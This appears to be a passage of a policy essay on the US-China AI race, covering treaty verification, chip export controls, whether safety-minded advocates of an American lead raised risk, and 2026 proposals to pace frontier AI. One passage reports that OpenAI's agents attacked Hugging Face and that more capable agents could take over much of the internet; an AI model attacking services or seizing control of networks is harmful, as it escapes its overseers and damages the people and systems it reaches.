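| 2% | 98% | 92% |
| 5% | 95% | 79% |
| 10% | 90% | 56% |
| 30% | 70% | No inspections needed |

The table assumes that inspectors raise no false alarms and find a project early enough to matter. But it shows why people who agree on how well inspections would work can still disagree about a treaty. A government that puts the risk of disaster at 10% can accept inspectors who catch just over half of secret projects, while one that puts it at 2% needs them to catch more than nine in ten. Aschenbrenner's doubts about verification therefore depend partly on his optimism about alignment.

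Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify compliance fairly well. They draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets. This problem is smallest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and when the economy doesn't yet depend on it. Katzke and Futerman believe both are true of superintelligence. A project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and states could keep those sites separate from military computers. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, suggests combining intelligence on energy use with outside auditors and controls built into chips.

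The first of those conditions has become doubtful. Companies now build enormous data centres to serve customers, and the same chips could train a dangerous system. A satellite can show that a site exists but not what its chips are doing, so inspectors would need access to the machines or to records of how companies use them. That access could expose commercial and military secrets, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. A government could also try to hide a data centre in a steelworks that already uses a lot of power. In a footnote, Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed.

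Katzke and Futerman also disagree with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum about how severely a treaty should punish cheating. Katzke and Futerman think strong penalties would rarely be necessary, because a state that trusted its rival to hold back would have no reason to cheat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think penalties would have to be very strong, perhaps even for small violations, because a state could gain so much by cheating. Which view is right depends on the government. A government that fears losing control of superintelligence doesn't want to build it, but one that is confident its engineers can control it does. A treaty has to restrain that second kind of government too, even if it comes to power after the treaty is signed.

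Even if nobody can verify an agreement, a government has choices other than racing. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare for any outcome, rather than try to win the race or restrict the pace of progress. It would do this by making its AI systems more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's military AI. Such defences would weaken the motive to race by making losing less frightening, but they would do much less about a rival that lost control of its own system.

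AI Frontiers proposed that the United States and China begin with a dialogue between officials and technical experts, and later set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The dialogue announced in September 2026 is a start, but neither country has publicly accepted a limit on the systems it may build, so inspectors would have nothing to verify yet.

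## Whether safety-minded advocates of a lead misjudged its effects

Some people urged the US government to seek a lead because they feared AI. If Katzke, Futerman and other critics are right, these advocates have increased the risk of the catastrophe they feared. Critics offer three explanations for their advice: the advocates didn't see that it would contribute to a race, they saw this but thought the danger was small, or they had something to gain.

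### What the advocates foresaw

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. In May 2026 Anthropic warned that neck-and-neck competition would push companies to release models without prudent testing. The company also objected to calling the competition a race, because the word suggests that one side can win for good. Both clearly understood that close competition pressures people to be careless. They thought a lead would relieve that pressure, but their critics think that trying to gain one adds to it.

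Much depends on how China responds. In its paper, Anthropic considers two responses and expects neither to matter much. In the paper's favourable scenario, Beijing spends more on its chip industry, but Chinese chipmakers stay years behind because they can't get the best equipment. Chinese laboratories might also make up for scarce chips with better algorithms, but Anthropic argues that the country with more chips can run more experiments and will probably find more algorithmic improvements.

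The scenario is less convincing about how Chinese leaders would react to losing. In it, the United States has an "overwhelming AI advantage", which deters aggression and gives it leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI and trade. But a government facing such an advantage might prefer sabotage or a crash programme to cooperation. In the newsletter post *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes on education, asks how China would react to the kind of advantage Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI that powerful. Aschenbrenner did expect rivals to be tempted to attack data centres before it was too late.

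China's behaviour so far doesn't fully support either side. Transformer found that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has also made no concerted effort to centralise control of the country's computing power, which a serious state AGI project would need. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that the Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, but he seems to have expected this too soon. However, Beijing has also faced American chip controls for four years without starting a visible crash programme, so the evidence doesn't yet show that denial measures provoke one.

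There is better evidence that American speed helps China keep up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese companies can train on the outputs of American models, use efficiency improvements that American companies have already proved, and buy the same training data later for less. They may also get ideas from blog posts, conversations and spies. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it had nobody to follow.

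If that is right, following the Americans closes about half of the gap. An American company that goes faster also speeds up its followers, while a measure that makes following harder widens the gap. Amodei's entente strategy called for both scaling up quickly and restricting chips. The drafting estimate counts much more against the scaling than against the restrictions.

### How much their writing changed policy

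A misjudgement in an essay does little harm unless someone in government acts on it. Transformer found two groups telling Washington that it was in a race, and most of the companies in its article did not need to believe in superintelligence to make that claim.

Mark Zuckerberg used the argument in 2018, when he told the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind China. Defence contractors used it to call for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Palantir and Scale AI won large contracts. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI".

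People worried about catastrophe had most influence on the chip controls. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank. It also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Transformer, citing a report in WIRED, credits the key work on the October 2022 controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. Besides Jason Matheny, they included Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers.

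The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling access to chips. Chhabra still supports the policy and told a Senate committee that the United States and its allies should keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Chhabra, 2025).

Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also supports the centre where the article's author works. The author's collaborators include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose view of the race the article supports. Transformer discloses both connections. The article's criticism is more credible because it is aimed at a network that Transformer's own funder paid for, but the article was still written to show that the race story is overstated.

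"Situational Awareness" and "Machines of Loving Grace" can't have prompted the chip export controls, which came 20 months before the first essay and two years before the second. The US-China commission asked for a Manhattan Project for AI five months after Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", but that timing doesn't prove it got the idea from him, and the government never started the project.

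Without these advocates, companies would probably have kept talking about a race, because doing so helped them win contracts and fight regulation. Chip controls would probably have been weaker, since Nvidia and a trade association representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against tightening them. American companies might then have had a smaller lead over China without developing AI any more slowly, so on this point the advocates look better than their critics suggest.

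Safety-minded advocates of a lead bear more responsibility for the belief, which spread among officials after ChatGPT came out, that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate permanently. In the race models, a runner-up is most willing to take risks when it holds this belief. But commercial and safety motives are hard to separate even here. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep pace. One official later concluded that he was using the claim as a sales pitch. OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to make AGI safe and beneficial.

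The events of autumn 2026 are a better test of the advocates' political judgement. In September Amodei asked for a slowdown at home and stricter controls on China. Trump attacked the slowdown, but NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that both men wanted to stop China from catching up. The administration was then avoiding harsher measures, partly because it feared Beijing would restrict rare earths. In November it restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, as Amodei had asked. Washington therefore adopted a measure that could widen the lead, but refused to give up any of the lead for safety.

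Futerman had predicted such a refusal in his reply to Aschenbrenner, but it is not clear evidence for his argument, because Trump opposed regulation for his own reasons. The data-centre rule also had wide support before Amodei wrote, since the House had voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close the same loophole. But if a plan needs the government to seek a lead and then use it for safety, its supporters should have expected that some governments would only seek the lead.

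Amodei may also have affected the race more by building AI than by writing about it. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a 2025 post on the LessWrong forum, calls him one of the people most responsible for the race that Anthropic now gives as its reason for building powerful AI. The commenter says Amodei gave OpenAI its current approach and then left to start a competitor. ChatGPT, which did more than any other product to start the commercial rush, came out after he left. Whether the commenter is right therefore depends on how much longer other researchers would have taken to develop the same methods without him, which nobody can measure.

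### Who gains from a lead

Shortly after publishing "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP. In 2026 Transformer reported that the fund was said to manage over $1.5 billion and mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres. His essay had called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and electricity. He presents the essay as a forecast, and someone who believed it would have good reason to invest accordingly. The fund therefore doesn't show whether he believed what he wrote, but he can now make money if spending on AI keeps growing.

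Anthropic gains from controls on its Chinese competitors, whose cheaper models threaten to take customers from it and OpenAI. In early June 2026, Anthropic also filed a draft for a stock-market listing, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, so investors will increasingly care how well it can compete with those companies.

Anthropic responds that it worries about authoritarian governments with powerful AI, not about the Chinese people or Chinese researchers. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that by not building the technology, Anthropic might leave it to authoritarian powers. He says the company has tried to put "prudence over profit" and has called for regulation even when people accused it of trying to write the rules in its own favour.

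His proposals for slowing down could cost the company money. ChinaTalk expects American laboratories to lose revenue in a slowdown, though it doubts that all of it would go to China. The export controls on China cost Anthropic much less, so they are weaker evidence of its sincerity. Nvidia's argument for selling chips to China also serves its own interests. Companies on both sides of the export debate would profit from the policies they favor, but that doesn't show which policy is safer.

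Money may not be the most important interest. The commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* who blames Amodei for the race also lists the desire to be important, the wish to have some control over huge events, and an inability to do nothing. The post describes people who want status and then persuade themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they will be the most careful. Some researchers probably think this way. But critics like to feel important too, and an accusation that applies to almost anyone doesn't show who is right about China.

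### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, AI company employees petitioned the US government for an international effort to pace AI in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei published his similarly named essay on 12 September. He had become convinced that investing in safety was no longer enough, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

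The essay proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

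Amodei asks democracies to keep a lead over China that is "as large as possible". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) says that Amodei wants Washington to refuse to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that any agreement would have to deal with the risk that a government secretly breaks it.

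Amodei's views on China have changed less than his views on speed. After DeepSeek's releases in early 2025, he wrote that export controls had become "even more existentially important", a line ChinaTalk quotes at the start of an interview with him. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, still described cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies, according to The Decoder. In the table, the entry for May comes from Anthropic's paper and the others come from Amodei's essays.

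| Date | How fast American AI should go | What to do about China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Democracies scale up quickly | Restrict chips, and offer benefits backed by a superior military |
| May 2026 | Companies keep releasing stronger models | Tighten controls, then discuss safety from a large lead |
| September 2026 | Slow down, starting with the democracies | Tighten controls, keep a large lead and try for an agreement |
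| November 2026 | Wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Don't let authoritarian states build AI first |

Amodei has therefore changed his advice about speed but still advises denying China chips. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, whereas today's models are worth studying. He doesn't say that his earlier advice was wrong. His new advice is close to Aschenbrenner's plan to use the lead to slow down in the middle of an intelligence explosion. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to improve itself, that point has already arrived.

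However, the lead is smaller than the plan assumed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. On a simple reading of ChinaTalk's figures, if American progress stopped today, Chinese companies would catch up in six or seven months. They might need about another six or seven months to pull ahead, because they would have nobody left to follow. A one-year delay would probably end the United States' lead, and a two-year delay could put China ahead, unless China slowed down too or tighter controls widened the gap first.

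Smaller delays are less likely to use up the lead. According to ChinaTalk, limiting American companies' computing power would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. It also considers a case in which American companies keep building models but release each one six months later than they otherwise would. If Chinese companies gain six months by following the Americans, this delay would deprive them of about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap could stay about the same or even grow.

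At the end of November, Amodei made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and he wants the government to be able to block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk. He also suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

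Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He estimates that the longer waiting period, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version, if companies kept it up throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. He calls the estimates highly uncertain. If they are roughly right, the present lead is already long enough for every proposal Amodei has put a number on, and the United States could start without first widening it.

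Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. This would also be an objection to Anthropic's paper of May 2026, in which the company hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, while the government tries hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If diplomacy fails because China is determined to race, he would fall back on the lead, resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China and using other means to slow China down.

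In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The difficulty of alignment also affects whether a lead would help. A somewhat larger lead could provide enough time if alignment needs only a year or two of careful work, but even the lead Anthropic hopes for is too short if it will take decades.

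Beijing's reaction to the September essay also shows a drawback of asking for restraint and a lead together. Two days after the essay appeared, Stan reported that Beijing had dismissed it as a Cold War script. Amodei's third step needs China's agreement, and the controls he favors on China make that agreement harder to get. He could reply that Beijing will bargain only once it is clearly behind, as Aschenbrenner also expects. No evidence yet shows whether the controls do more to hinder an agreement or to bring one about.

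### Tegmark's two camps

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (October 2025), Max Tegmark tried to make people in AI safety say whether they were in Camp A, which wants to race to superintelligence safely, or Camp B, which doesn't want to race at all. People in Camp A usually argue that capitalism, China or something else makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first.

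Tegmark points out that members of both camps, including Amodei and Altman, signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. A 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it. Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign it, and none did. One person at a top company told him that he would have signed but feared it might hurt his career.

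Refusing to sign the statement doesn't prove that someone wants to race. One commenter on Tegmark's post, who seems to work at OpenAI, thought the statement was too vague to turn into law and expected a prohibition to drive development into secrecy. Another complained that Tegmark ignored a common position, which is to work hard for global coordination, prepare for a world that rushes ahead anyway, and not ask a relatively responsible developer to stop alone.

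Several people in this dispute hold some version of that position. Lifland wants a pause now and a lead as insurance. Amodei wants to stay ahead of China, as Camp A does, but also wants binding rules, which Tegmark associates with Camp B. Whether to build AI before China is a separate question from whether the law should restrain the builders, but Tegmark treats them as nearly the same question when he divides people into these camps.

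*Plan 1 and Plan 2* suggests sorting work, rather than people, by which of two plans it helps. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination, and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well if the race continues. The post argues that someone who expects Plan 1 to fail can still support it, and that Plan 1 deserves more money because Plan 2 already gets far more. One commenter replied that the plans conflict, since people who give up on stopping the race will want to go faster. This is true of a national crash programme, which would at best help with Plan 2 and would make Plan 1 harder, but safety research and chips that inspectors can monitor would help with both.

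Some readers doubted the sincerity of people who claim to support both a lead and a slowdown. When a commenter proposed a third group that funds both strategies because it can't tell which will work, another called the group "fake" and said that nearly everybody who claims to belong to it really supports racing. Others thought this unfair, and one said that some of the people he had spoken to seemed sincere. People's responses to a specific proposal would be better evidence of their sincerity than the camp they choose, because someone who wants both should be willing to accept a slowdown that the present lead is large enough to allow.

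One reader of Tegmark's post had already given up his belief in building superintelligence "before someone evil" did, because he realised how hard it would be to align. He still works on alignment because he suspects the attempt to stop the race will fail.
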